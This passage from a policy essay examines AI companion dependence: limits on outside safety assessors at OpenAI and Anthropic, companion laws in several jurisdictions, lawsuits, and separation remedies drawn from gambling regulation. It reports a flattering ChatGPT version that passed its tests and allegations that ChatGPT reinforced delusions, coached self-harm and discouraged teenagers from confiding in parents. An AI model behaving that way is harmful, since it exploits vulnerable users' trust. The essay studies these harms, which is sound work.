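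Anthropic also dropped part of the investigation before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a provider with the same control over an audit could drop a check on dependence once it became clear what the assessor might find.

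Apollo Research has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both organisations may tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

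Companies have a stronger case for redacting details of how they train their models than for redacting figures on dependence. A rival could use a training method to build a better model, but would gain little from learning that 0.15% or 0.5% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of dependence. OpenAI would still have a commercial reason to hide a bad figure, so it would have to agree in advance that the assessor could publish it.

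Assessors may also struggle to learn how OpenAI makes decisions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Without them, an assessor in 2025 might have learned that HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT, had passed its tests, but not that the tone team had objected to it.

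Conversations with staff are restricted too. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The team can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can verify it independently. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

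Apollo is already unhappy with its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December). Apollo was able to say so publicly, which is some evidence of its independence.

### Who pays the assessors

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and office space. OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer every outside assessor compensation whatever the result, and some declined it. Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially.

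These terms are better than those of Gujarat's old system, in which every auditor depended on fees from the plants it audited. But the AI companies still control most of what Gujarat's regulator stopped the plants from controlling.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | Assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The plant | The regulator, at random | The AI company |
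| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI take no fee |
| Can others check the findings? | Rarely | Engineers repeat about a fifth of readings | Not where the company redacts the evidence |
| Who gets the full findings? | The regulator | The regulator | At OpenAI, a board committee gets Transluce's |

An assessor that takes no money can still fear losing access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again, much as an honest auditor in Gujarat could lose a client. Job offers can also create conflicts. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He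 thinks its assignment looks much like contract work.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless gave these organisations access voluntarily, and the assessors have been unusually open about their limits. Neither programme covers dedicated companion apps, where users seem to form the strongest bonds. Those apps' providers would have to invite assessors themselves, and a provider with something to hide would have little reason to do so unless a law required it.

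## What the law requires of companion providers

California and New York regulate AI companions, but neither state's companion law requires providers to allow outside assessment or to check users for dependence. China's rules require providers to respond when a user shows signs of dependence. A proposed law in Europe would ban some features that cause dependence, but only to protect minors.

### Suicide protocols in California and New York

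California's governor approved the state's companion law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on 13 October 2025. The law requires every provider to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Providers must also remind users to take a break at least every three hours, but only if they know the user is a minor.

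This law would do almost nothing for Ruth, because she is an adult, knows that her companion isn't human, and has never mentioned suicide. If her provider read that she had missed two shifts and failed to cut down, it could do nothing and still comply.

An official analysis of California's *SB 243* (2025) said the bill was meant to address "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in replies to users who mention suicide or self-harm. But the law has no rule against a companion that begs users to stay or makes them feel guilty for leaving.

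From July 2027, providers must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the office will publish the data. The numbers will be hard to interpret because they depend on both each provider's detection threshold and how many users are in distress. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't require anyone to publish error rates.

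A user injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The rule on break reminders gives providers a reason not to check ages carefully, because it doesn't apply to a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 unless someone can prove that the provider knew the claim was false.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires providers to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services. Providers must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Ruth, who chats for two hours a night, would see only the first notice.

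New York doesn't require providers to report anything. The attorney general can ask a court for up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, or about $5.5 million a year, which is slightly more than Character.AI earned in its best reported month. But New York's duty doesn't cover dependence, so a provider can't be fined for ignoring it. If the duty did cover dependence, a penalty of that size could change a small provider's decision. The hypothetical subscription provider that would lose $174,000 a year by curbing dependence would do so once its chance of getting caught passed about 3%.

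The two states also define companions differently. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt even if many people confide in it. California's law covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else, so OpenAI would have a harder time arguing that ChatGPT isn't covered there.

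In June 2026 New York's lawmakers passed a much stricter bill on minors and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, it would ban companions from flattering users under 18 or implying a personal relationship with them. Providers would have to check a user's age before offering such features, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. They would therefore gain nothing by staying ignorant of their users' ages.

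### China's duty to respond to dependence

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to requiring a provider to act in a case like Ruth's. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote them with four other government bodies. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026), a provider must display a noticeable alert when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addictive behaviour, give a reminder to anyone who has chatted for more than two hours without stopping, and end the service immediately when a user asks to leave.

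The rule on leaving would forbid the "one more thing" message that kept people chatting in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. It is also easy to enforce, because an inspector with an ordinary account could say goodbye 200 times and read the replies without seeing anyone else's conversations.

The rule on dependence is much weaker. The provider has to recognise the signs, so it could avoid most of its duty by setting a high threshold. The alert need only state that the content comes from AI, which Ruth already knows. She could dismiss it and chat until three in the morning, and her provider would still have complied without losing revenue.

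Yet Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao closed their custom companions, a much bigger step than the alerts and reminders that Yang describes. Their owners may have doubted that they could detect dependence reliably, or decided that companions earned too little to justify the legal risk. Companions were only one feature of these general apps, and ByteDance kept its dedicated companion app open. Contented users lost their companions along with dependent ones. A mild rule can therefore have harsh effects if companies would rather drop a feature than police it.

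### The EU's ban on designs that create dependence

The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it, and they may amend it first.

Article 14 covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). A companion could still be friendly to a 15-year-old, provided that its friendliness was unlikely to make her dependent. The proposal is therefore narrower than the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, suggested when she said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv,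 *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

Whether a feature breaks this rule depends largely on what "likely" means. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm replies raised attachment. For every 23 people, they produced about one extra case of someone who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If the effect were the same in minors, each child would have about a 4% chance of becoming an extra case, so a provider could argue that warmth was unlikely to create a dependency. If the provider had a million users who were minors, a regulator could reply that warmth would produce about 43,000 extra cases and was almost certain to create some.

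The provider could also argue that warmth caused only attachment, which the proposal allows, since the trial found no effect on mental health or social life. The regulator would then need an agreed definition of dependence, which doesn't exist.

Official guidance could settle some of this. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, already requires "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors, and the Commission has published more than 60 pages of guidelines explaining them (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Guidelines for Article 14 could specify how long a provider must test a feature and how much extra dependence is too much. Without them, each provider would initially decide both for itself.

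### Testing before and after release

Providers would have to assess the risks before releasing a companion. Roeingh describes one that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. Each message looks harmless, but over months she may come to rely on the companion instead of on people. A month-long test could easily fail to detect this, and it would not have detected Ruth's problems, which began in her fifth month.

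The proposal would also require monitoring after release, which is more likely to catch slow harm, but it exempts micro and small enterprises. The EU normally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. If that definition applies, a companion company with fewer than 50 staff, earning about 44 cents per user per month as Character.AI does, could have around two million monthly users and still be exempt from monitoring.

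Roeingh identifies another gap. Article 14 doesn't expressly cover training, which can make a chatbot agreeable and humanlike even if no one adds a feature for that purpose. The ban on "system behaviors" might still cover the resulting behaviour, but an inspector would have to show that this behaviour was likely to create dependence. Checking whether the provider had trained for longer conversations wouldn't be enough.

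### The limit on memory and its safety exception

Article 14 would also stop companions, by default, from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. The Commission reasons that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A companion that remembers past conversations can also make a child feel known, though memory made little difference to attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

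Roeingh shows why the exception is necessary. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a companion that has no record of them the next day could miss how serious an ordinary-sounding complaint is. Few people would object to using memory in that case.

A less urgent disclosure is harder to classify. Suppose a 15-year-old says she has stopped seeing her friends because she prefers her companion. Remembering this later could help the companion encourage her to call one of them, but it could also help the companion seem closer to her than her friends are. A provider that reads the exception broadly can store almost anything emotional and justify it as a safety measure, while a narrow reading deprives the companion of information it needs to respond to dependence.

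A provider could separate the two uses by having a detector analyze months of records and send the companion a single instruction, such as to stop prolonging conversations, without passing on what the girl had said. But the ban covers analysis of earlier conversations as well as the conversations themselves, so the provider would probably need the safety exception even to send this instruction. The final law could explicitly allow such instructions.

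The limit would be hardest on teenagers who already had a companion with a long memory, so its effective date would matter too.

### What parents and adults would get

The KIDS Act would bar most children under 13 from having their own social media accounts but let them use AI companions under parental control. The European Parliament had earlier proposed a minimum age of 16 for companions, or 13 with a parent's consent (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

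Parental control depends on parents knowing what their children do. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children and teenagers. It found that 40% of those aged 11 and 12 used general AI tools every week, while the figure based on their parents' answers was 26%. Sixteen percent of this age group regularly used companions, although most services ban children under 13. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

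Among the companion users surveyed, 59% said they spent more time on companions than they would like, compared with 45% of general chatbot users. Galissaire warns that this isn't evidence of addiction. The responses do suggest that many young users would welcome a limit they didn't have to enforce themselves.

Adults would get little protection. However, the duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18, so Ruth might receive a minor's protections if she refused an age check. She would lose them if she proved her age, even though she would be just as dependent.

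Other EU laws may help adults. The AI Act bans some manipulative practices, but *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer group BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble". In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot that the EU placed under its strictest platform rules (BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026)). Companies subject to these rules must assess and reduce systemic risks and, under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could ask about dependence, but the company would be paying its own auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system.

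### How much each law leaves to the provider

| | California | New York | China | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the provider look for dependence? | No | No | Yes, in users of any age | It must assess whether its design creates dependence in minors |
| Main duties | Crisis referrals; breaks for known minors | Crisis referrals; "not human" notices | Alerts; two-hour reminders; easy exit | No designs likely to create dependence; limited memory |
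| Required public figures | Number of crisis referrals, from 2027 | None | None in Yang's account | None in Roeingh's account |
| Who enforces it? | Injured users, through the courts | Attorney general | Government regulators | Authorities that supervise the AI Act |
| Cost of a breach | $1,000 per violation, or actual damage if higher | Up to $15,000 a day | No figure in Yang's account | None until it becomes law |

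Regulators can check notices, reminders and goodbyes from outside the company. The duties that matter most to Ruth would be much harder to check, because the provider chooses the signs of dependence in China and would make the first judgement about its own design in Europe. Galissaire explains that the KIDS Act would give the authorities that supervise the AI Act power to investigate that judgement. But they would have no published rate of dependence to compare it with, as there is for problem gambling.

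### Fines, inquiries and lawsuits

Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025 after finding that it had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective way of keeping minors out. Neither finding required evidence that users had become dependent on Replika.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the company behind Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. The agency asked how they made money from engagement and how they measured and limited harm to children. Companies must answer such orders, so the inquiry could reveal what providers know about dependence among minors. But the inquiry is not an accusation of lawbreaking, and it carries no fine for what the companies disclose.

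Eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June, and 42 states led by New York are investigating the company, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves. Arizona makes the allegation closest to dependence, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

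OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. It also said it wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, possibly after all the incidents in the lawsuits. Common Sense Media has since reported that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

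The states are relying on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead the public about a product. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta, arguing that the company had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they weren't. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and in August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million.

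That is much more than a provider risks under any companion law. New York's attorney general would have to collect the maximum daily penalty from one provider for about 170 years to reach it. In August, Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state that it had designed its products to be addictive to children.

These cases show that courts and states can impose penalties large enough to matter, but the cases concern social media and children. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI will probably argue that the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's replies as speech, and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The second argument would be hard to answer in Ruth's case, because her divorce and her move could explain her loneliness on their own.

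Earlier lawsuits against companion providers have not resolved the question either. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over harm to minors, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Settlements compensate families sooner, but they leave other providers without a ruling on what the companies should have done.

### A duty of care or narrower rules

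Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the law to impose a duty of care on providers, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm instead of following a fixed list of features and notices. A provider that replaced a banned feature with an equally harmful one would still be liable. If the duty covered adults, it could help Ruth even though no legislature had anticipated her case.

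The weakness of a duty of care is that nobody knows exactly what it requires until a court decides. A provider might offer Ruth a break, train her companion to accept goodbyes and suggest that she call her brother. If she still lost her job, a jury would have to decide whether those steps were reasonable, with little evidence about which measures work. A cautious company might close the accounts of lonely people to avoid liability.

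The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, warns against bans and against a patchwork of state rules. The Chinese closures support its concern about bans, because people lost companions that may have been helping them. They also show that a government can cause such losses without banning companions.

The differences between state laws are less of a problem so far. A provider could satisfy both California's and New York's notice rules by showing every user a message at the start of each day and every three hours that suggests a break and says the companion isn't human. That would annoy some adults but cost very little.

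Conflicts over memory could be more serious. The January version of New York's stricter bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped a companion from using what a minor had said about their health more than twelve hours earlier, with no express exception for safety. A provider whose companion remembered a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could have complied with the European proposal and broken New York's rule. Lawmakers later amended the bill, but a provider working in many places would have to follow every such change.

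A single federal law could solve this, but Congress has several competing proposals. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safer designs for children and independent audits. The CHATBOT Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, focuses on parental controls (eWeek, *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*). A House bill from July would require developers to regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026, *Tailored design, privacy rules drive latest US chatbot bill*).

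A national law could also be too narrow. Britain plans to restrict "intimate functionalities" for people under 18. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* argues that if the restriction covers only features designed for sexual conversation, it could miss general chatbots and the emotional bonds that cause dependence. States can try different definitions while the evidence is poor, but this is useful only if someone compares the results. A Virginia legislative commission's study, JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), recommends reviewing the effects of chatbot laws after they pass.

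### Liability and the incentive not to look

Consumer protection law penalises a gap between what a company knows about its product and what it tells the public. A provider can close that gap by making the product safer, by disclosing the harm, or by never measuring dependence. If it never measures dependence, there will be no internal report showing that it knew, for example, that 10,000 of its users were harmfully dependent.

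Doing nothing costs the invented subscription provider an expected $50,000 a year in fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Suppose that evidence of what it knew would quadruple this to $200,000, because juries punish a company more if it ignored harm it had found. Acting would remove the risk but cost $174,000 in margin, so it would be the less expensive choice only if such evidence existed.

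| What the provider does | Margin lost | Expected cost of fines, lawsuits and reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Looks but does not act | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Looks and acts | $174,000 | $0 | $174,000 |

Once this provider has looked, liability works as intended, because acting on the results costs less than ignoring them. But the provider saves $124,000 a year by never looking. Higher damages for harm that a company knew about would not change this, because they would raise only the cost in the second row. A penalty for failing to look would raise the cost in the first row. If the penalty added more than $124,000 a year to that expected cost, the provider would look and then act.

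Negligence law can provide part of that penalty, because a company may be liable for harm it should have known about. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. Companion providers would struggle to claim that dependence was unforeseeable now that OpenAI and MIT have published a study of it. This is the best argument for a duty of care over a law that depends on proving deception. The argument would be stronger if the duty expressly included measuring harm.

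Proving that a companion caused the harm would still be difficult. Under the January version of New York's bill, if users harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the defendant could show otherwise. This presumption makes sense when a transcript contains the encouragement, but it could be unfair in cases of gradual dependence, because a provider can't easily prove that Ruth would have missed her shifts without the companion.

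The evidence that liability discourages research is weak. OpenAI published its 0.15% estimate in October 2025, when it already faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Lawsuits have multiplied since then, and OpenAI does not appear to have updated the figure, though it has continued to publish its tests of how chatbots reply. Lawyers may see those tests as evidence of care and a count of attached users as evidence of harm. But OpenAI may have had reasons unrelated to liability, such as doubts about its method.

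Lawmakers could make it less risky for providers to measure dependence by barring plaintiffs from using a provider's published dependence figures as proof of fault. Victims would lose some evidence, and a provider might publish a bad figure mainly to gain the protection. Lawmakers could reduce the second problem by protecting only providers that also acted on what they found.

A duty to measure, such as the one in the House bill, would stop providers from choosing not to look. But a provider could still lower its reported figure every year just by raising its detection threshold, so the law would also have to set the measurement method or give someone other than the provider the right to choose it.

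## Separating the job of policing from the profit

Structural separation means that the body policing harm must not be the one that profits from use. A mild form would let an outsider choose how a provider measures dependence. Stronger forms would ban some of the provider's sources of revenue or replace the provider with a public service. Few people have proposed any of these specifically for AI companions, and nobody appears to have published a plan for an outside body to detect dependence among companion users. Most of the evidence comes from gambling.

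The best-known modern argument for separation comes from Lina Khan, a legal scholar who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), she argued that a company such as Amazon has a conflict of interest when it runs a marketplace and also sells in it, because it can exploit other sellers' data and rank its own goods first. Regulators could ban such conduct, but they would have to detect it inside systems that only the company understands. Khan preferred to bar companies from doing both. Congress imposed a similar rule in 1906, when it stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

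Khan's point about enforcement also applies to companions. A provider's motives for choosing a high threshold wouldn't matter if somebody else set it. However, her remedy separates businesses that can each support themselves. Policing dependence earns nothing, so a company split off from Replika to do it would need a law giving it an income and access to Replika's records.

### A safety team with a veto

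The mildest form of separation keeps policing inside the company but lets a wellbeing team block releases. The team's members would get no bonuses tied to use or revenue, and only the board could overrule or dismiss them. With the power to block releases, OpenAI's tone team could have stopped the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

Banks have tried a similar separation with their risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk managers. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. They also performed better financially, so their risk managers were probably saving them money. A team that helped dependent subscribers leave, however, would often cost its employer money, so it would face more pressure to give way than the risk managers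 did.

Shi and colleagues want regulation to require that emotional support be "decoupled from engagement metrics", but they don't explain how. OpenAI could leave emotional conversations out of the return rates it uses to choose between models, but the same model would still answer both Ruth and someone who wants a recipe. Decoupling would be hardest for a dedicated companion app, which has few other conversations to measure.

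### Detection by an outside body

An outside body could choose the markers of dependence, set the threshold and check what the provider did about flagged users. Several European and South American countries have "data vaults" of gambling records. According to *‘Playing to extinction’*, these vaults have helped to show whether operators obey the law and to track signs of harm.

Britain has a narrower system. Online gamblers there hold three accounts on average, according to the Gambling Commission, so each operator may see only part of what a customer loses. In 2020 the Commission challenged the industry to build a "single customer view" that would show a person's gambling across operators.

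The resulting scheme, GamProtect, shares much less than that. It starts when a customer tells an operator about a serious problem, such as a gambling addiction. The operator closes the account and sends the customer's name, date of birth and contact details to a shared system. Other members then close any matching accounts, normally without learning the reason. The *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) from the ICO, the privacy regulator, describes a more ambitious idea in which operators would score customers on agreed markers of harm and share the details of those at high risk. The operators never fully developed it.

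*GamProtect Launch Event* (Miller, 2024) reports that the scheme had identified 5,527 people by September 2024, and that 88% of them had an account with at least one other member operator. Most could have kept gambling elsewhere if the first operator had closed only its own account. By March 2026 GamProtect covered 12,778 people. But it helps only people who have told an operator about their gambling problem, so it would have missed the QuinnBet customer who placed 7,000 bets in a day.

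Outsiders also know little about how well the scheme works. The Gambling Commission's *GamProtect* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, shows that the regulator had no count of blocked attempts to gamble. The commission refused to say whether it had any record of registered people who gambled anyway.

Copying GamProtect's automatic closures would be dangerous for companion users, because Ruth could lose all her companions at once over a single flag. A shared flag could instead require every provider to stop prolonging her conversations and offer her help.

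The outside body would also need money that providers couldn't withdraw. British gambling operators used to contribute voluntarily to research and treatment. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy, which for online operators is 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, and public bodies decide how to spend the money.

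The levy has made funding more secure, but it is too early to know whether it has reduced harm. GambleAware, the charity that had built up much of the treatment network, closed in 2026 after years of criticism for taking industry money. SBC News (2026) describes the handover as "far from smooth" and reports doubts that the new system can immediately match the charity's work. In November the government provisionally allocated £39.7 million to 40 organisations for prevention (Evans, 2026).

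A 1.1% levy on companion apps' mobile earnings would raise about $6.6 million a year worldwide if the apps kept earning at their early 2026 rate. This might pay for one small body, but not for one in every country unless the levy also covered general chatbots.

### A register that covers every app

An independent register lets people exclude themselves from many companies at once. Gamstop does this for online gambling in Britain. A person fills in one form, and every licensed site must refuse their bets for a period they choose, from six months to five years. Gamstop (2026) reports that the register covered 614,738 people in July 2026, and that more than half of them had chosen five years. The total is 48 times as many people as GamProtect had in March.

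An evaluation by the research company Ipsos found that 75% of GAMSTOP users had stopped gambling online after registering and almost half had stopped gambling altogether (SBC News, *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape*, 2025). People who register already want to stop, so some would have managed without it. About 8% of users had bet with unlicensed operators (SBC News, *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market*, 2025). Some illegal sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop" casinos.

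A companion register would need no access to anyone's messages and no agreed definition of dependence, because users would decide for themselves whether to join. On the day in June when Ruth deleted her app, she could have used the register to block herself from it and its rivals for six months, instead of reinstalling it the next morning. It would not have helped her in May, when she hadn't yet tried to cut down.

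The register would have to be very easy to use. Until late 2013, gamblers on the terminals of Norway's state operator, Norsk Tipping, had to phone the company to exclude themselves, and 56 did so in the third quarter of that year. After the company added a self-exclusion button to the terminals, the number rose to 333 in the next quarter and 622 in the one after, according to *Vedtak om ilegging av overtredelsesgebyr* (2025), a decision by the Norwegian regulator, Lotteritilsynet. Many people later reversed their exclusions, so a button works best with a minimum exclusion period.

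Someone who had registered would be harder to recognise on a companion app than on a gambling site. British gambling operators must verify a customer's identity, while a companion app may collect only an email address, and Ruth could create a new one in a minute. The register could match phone numbers or app store accounts instead.

General chatbots raise another problem, because someone who registers may still need ChatGPT for work. OpenAI could give registered users an impersonal version with no memory of private conversations. The register should also let users say goodbye and save their chats before they lose access. Some might prefer a smaller step, such as blocking companions between midnight and 7 a.m.

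### Bans on some kinds of revenue

A law could also ban revenue that rewards providers for prolonging conversations. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that the law should separate commercial from non-commercial conversations and prohibit undisclosed promotion inside companion chats.

One of Figueroa's examples comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who installed Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes the companion wrote that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. The picture was blurred and suggestive, and she had to subscribe to see it clearly. He also mentions a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend.

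His ban would still allow labelled advertisements, which can make long conversations profitable. A ban on all advertising inside companion chats would do more. The hypothetical provider that earned 3 cents an hour from advertising would lose money if it got its dependent users to chat less, but without advertising it would save $120,000 a year in computing costs.

A company banned from showing ads might start charging for subscriptions, which would give it a reason to stop dependent users from cancelling. The ban would also hurt people who can't afford to pay, because advertising helps fund free use of apps such as Character.AI.

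American accounting went through a similar change after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Challenging Enron's accounts could have cost the firm both sources of income. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a regulator to inspect their work.

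But companies still pay their own auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the regulator found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The regulator deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, and the figure doesn't show what would have happened without the ban. Still, banning one source of revenue didn't solve the whole problem, and a ban on advertising would leave providers with subscription revenue to protect.

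### Public and non-profit companions

A government or charity could run a companion without needing to profit from it. Norway does this with gambling through Norsk Tipping, a state-owned company with exclusive rights to most legal gambling. Nearly all its customers must register, so it can enforce a single loss limit across its games. In 2019 the limit was 20,000 kroner a month, about €1,700, and a tenth of that for people aged 18 to 20. The company has since lowered the limit.

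*Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) analysed the records of 39,995 Norsk Tipping customers. The top 1% provided 17.9% of losses, whereas the top 1% of British online accounts provided 37.4% of revenue. Lotteries explain part of the difference, because their losses are spread more evenly. But the gap was even wider for online casino games, where the top 1% provided 16.3% in Norway and almost 60% for virtual casino games in Britain. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian and British studies ranked customers differently. Rossow and colleagues think Norway's limits are probably part of the explanation.

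Norsk Tipping has also shown it will give up revenue. It phones its heaviest losers to encourage them to think about their gambling, and tested the calls in a randomised trial with 1,003 people in each of three groups. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports that expected losses over a year fell by 30% among people assigned a phone call, 13% among those assigned a letter and 7% among those the company didn't contact. No companion provider is known to have published a comparable trial.

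But state ownership has not stopped the business from growing. SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026) reports that Norsk Tipping's online casino doubled its users from 200,000 in 2020 to 400,000 in 2025, and that the regulator ordered it to introduce more controls. The company's income pays for sport and welfare projects, so the public benefits when people gamble more. However, Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* reports that the share of people gambling with foreign companies fell from 3.8% to 2.6% in a year, and that the regulator has described the monopoly's growth as a side effect of drawing players away from them.

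Public ownership doesn't remove the need for an outside regulator, since Norsk Tipping has made the same kind of mistake as British operators. In January 2024 an update broke the self-exclusion tool in its iPhone app. The company didn't notice until a customer complained four months later. Lotteritilsynet estimated that about 240 people had been unable to exclude themselves, and fined the company 36 million kroner, or 0.35% of its annual revenue. A Swedish operator had found a similar fault by itself within about two weeks.

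A state monopoly on companions would be much worse than one on gambling. The government would have to close private apps, which would cause the distress seen in China, and it would then hold millions of people's intimate conversations. A non-profit companion that competed with private ones would avoid both problems. Its operator might still seek high usage to impress funders, so funders should judge it on users' wellbeing instead.

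Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users take their companion's memory with them, which would make users more likely to switch. Ruth could then move to a provider that did not profit from her late nights, although an export may not preserve the companion's personality.

### How each form does on the three questions

| Form of separation | Can it detect dependence? | Will anyone act when it costs revenue? | Can an outsider verify both? |
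|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team with a veto | As well as the provider can | Only if the board supports the team | No, unless the team can publish its findings |
| Outside detection | Yes, with access to records | Yes, if the body can order the provider to act | Yes |
| Independent register | Only in people who recognise their problem | Yes, if every provider must join | Yes, by registering test accounts |
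| Advertising ban | No | More likely, except with subscribers | Only that the advertisements have gone |
| Public or non-profit provider | As well as a private provider can | More likely, but growth may still tempt it | Only with a separate regulator |

Only outside detection could pass all three questions, and it has no full precedent. A register would be much easier to set up and could start helping people before researchers agree on a definition of dependence.

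### Detecting dependence without reading chats

The most serious objection to outside detection is privacy. However, an outside body could do most of the job without seeing any messages, in five steps:

1. The body writes the detection software and sets the threshold. The provider runs the software on its own computers.
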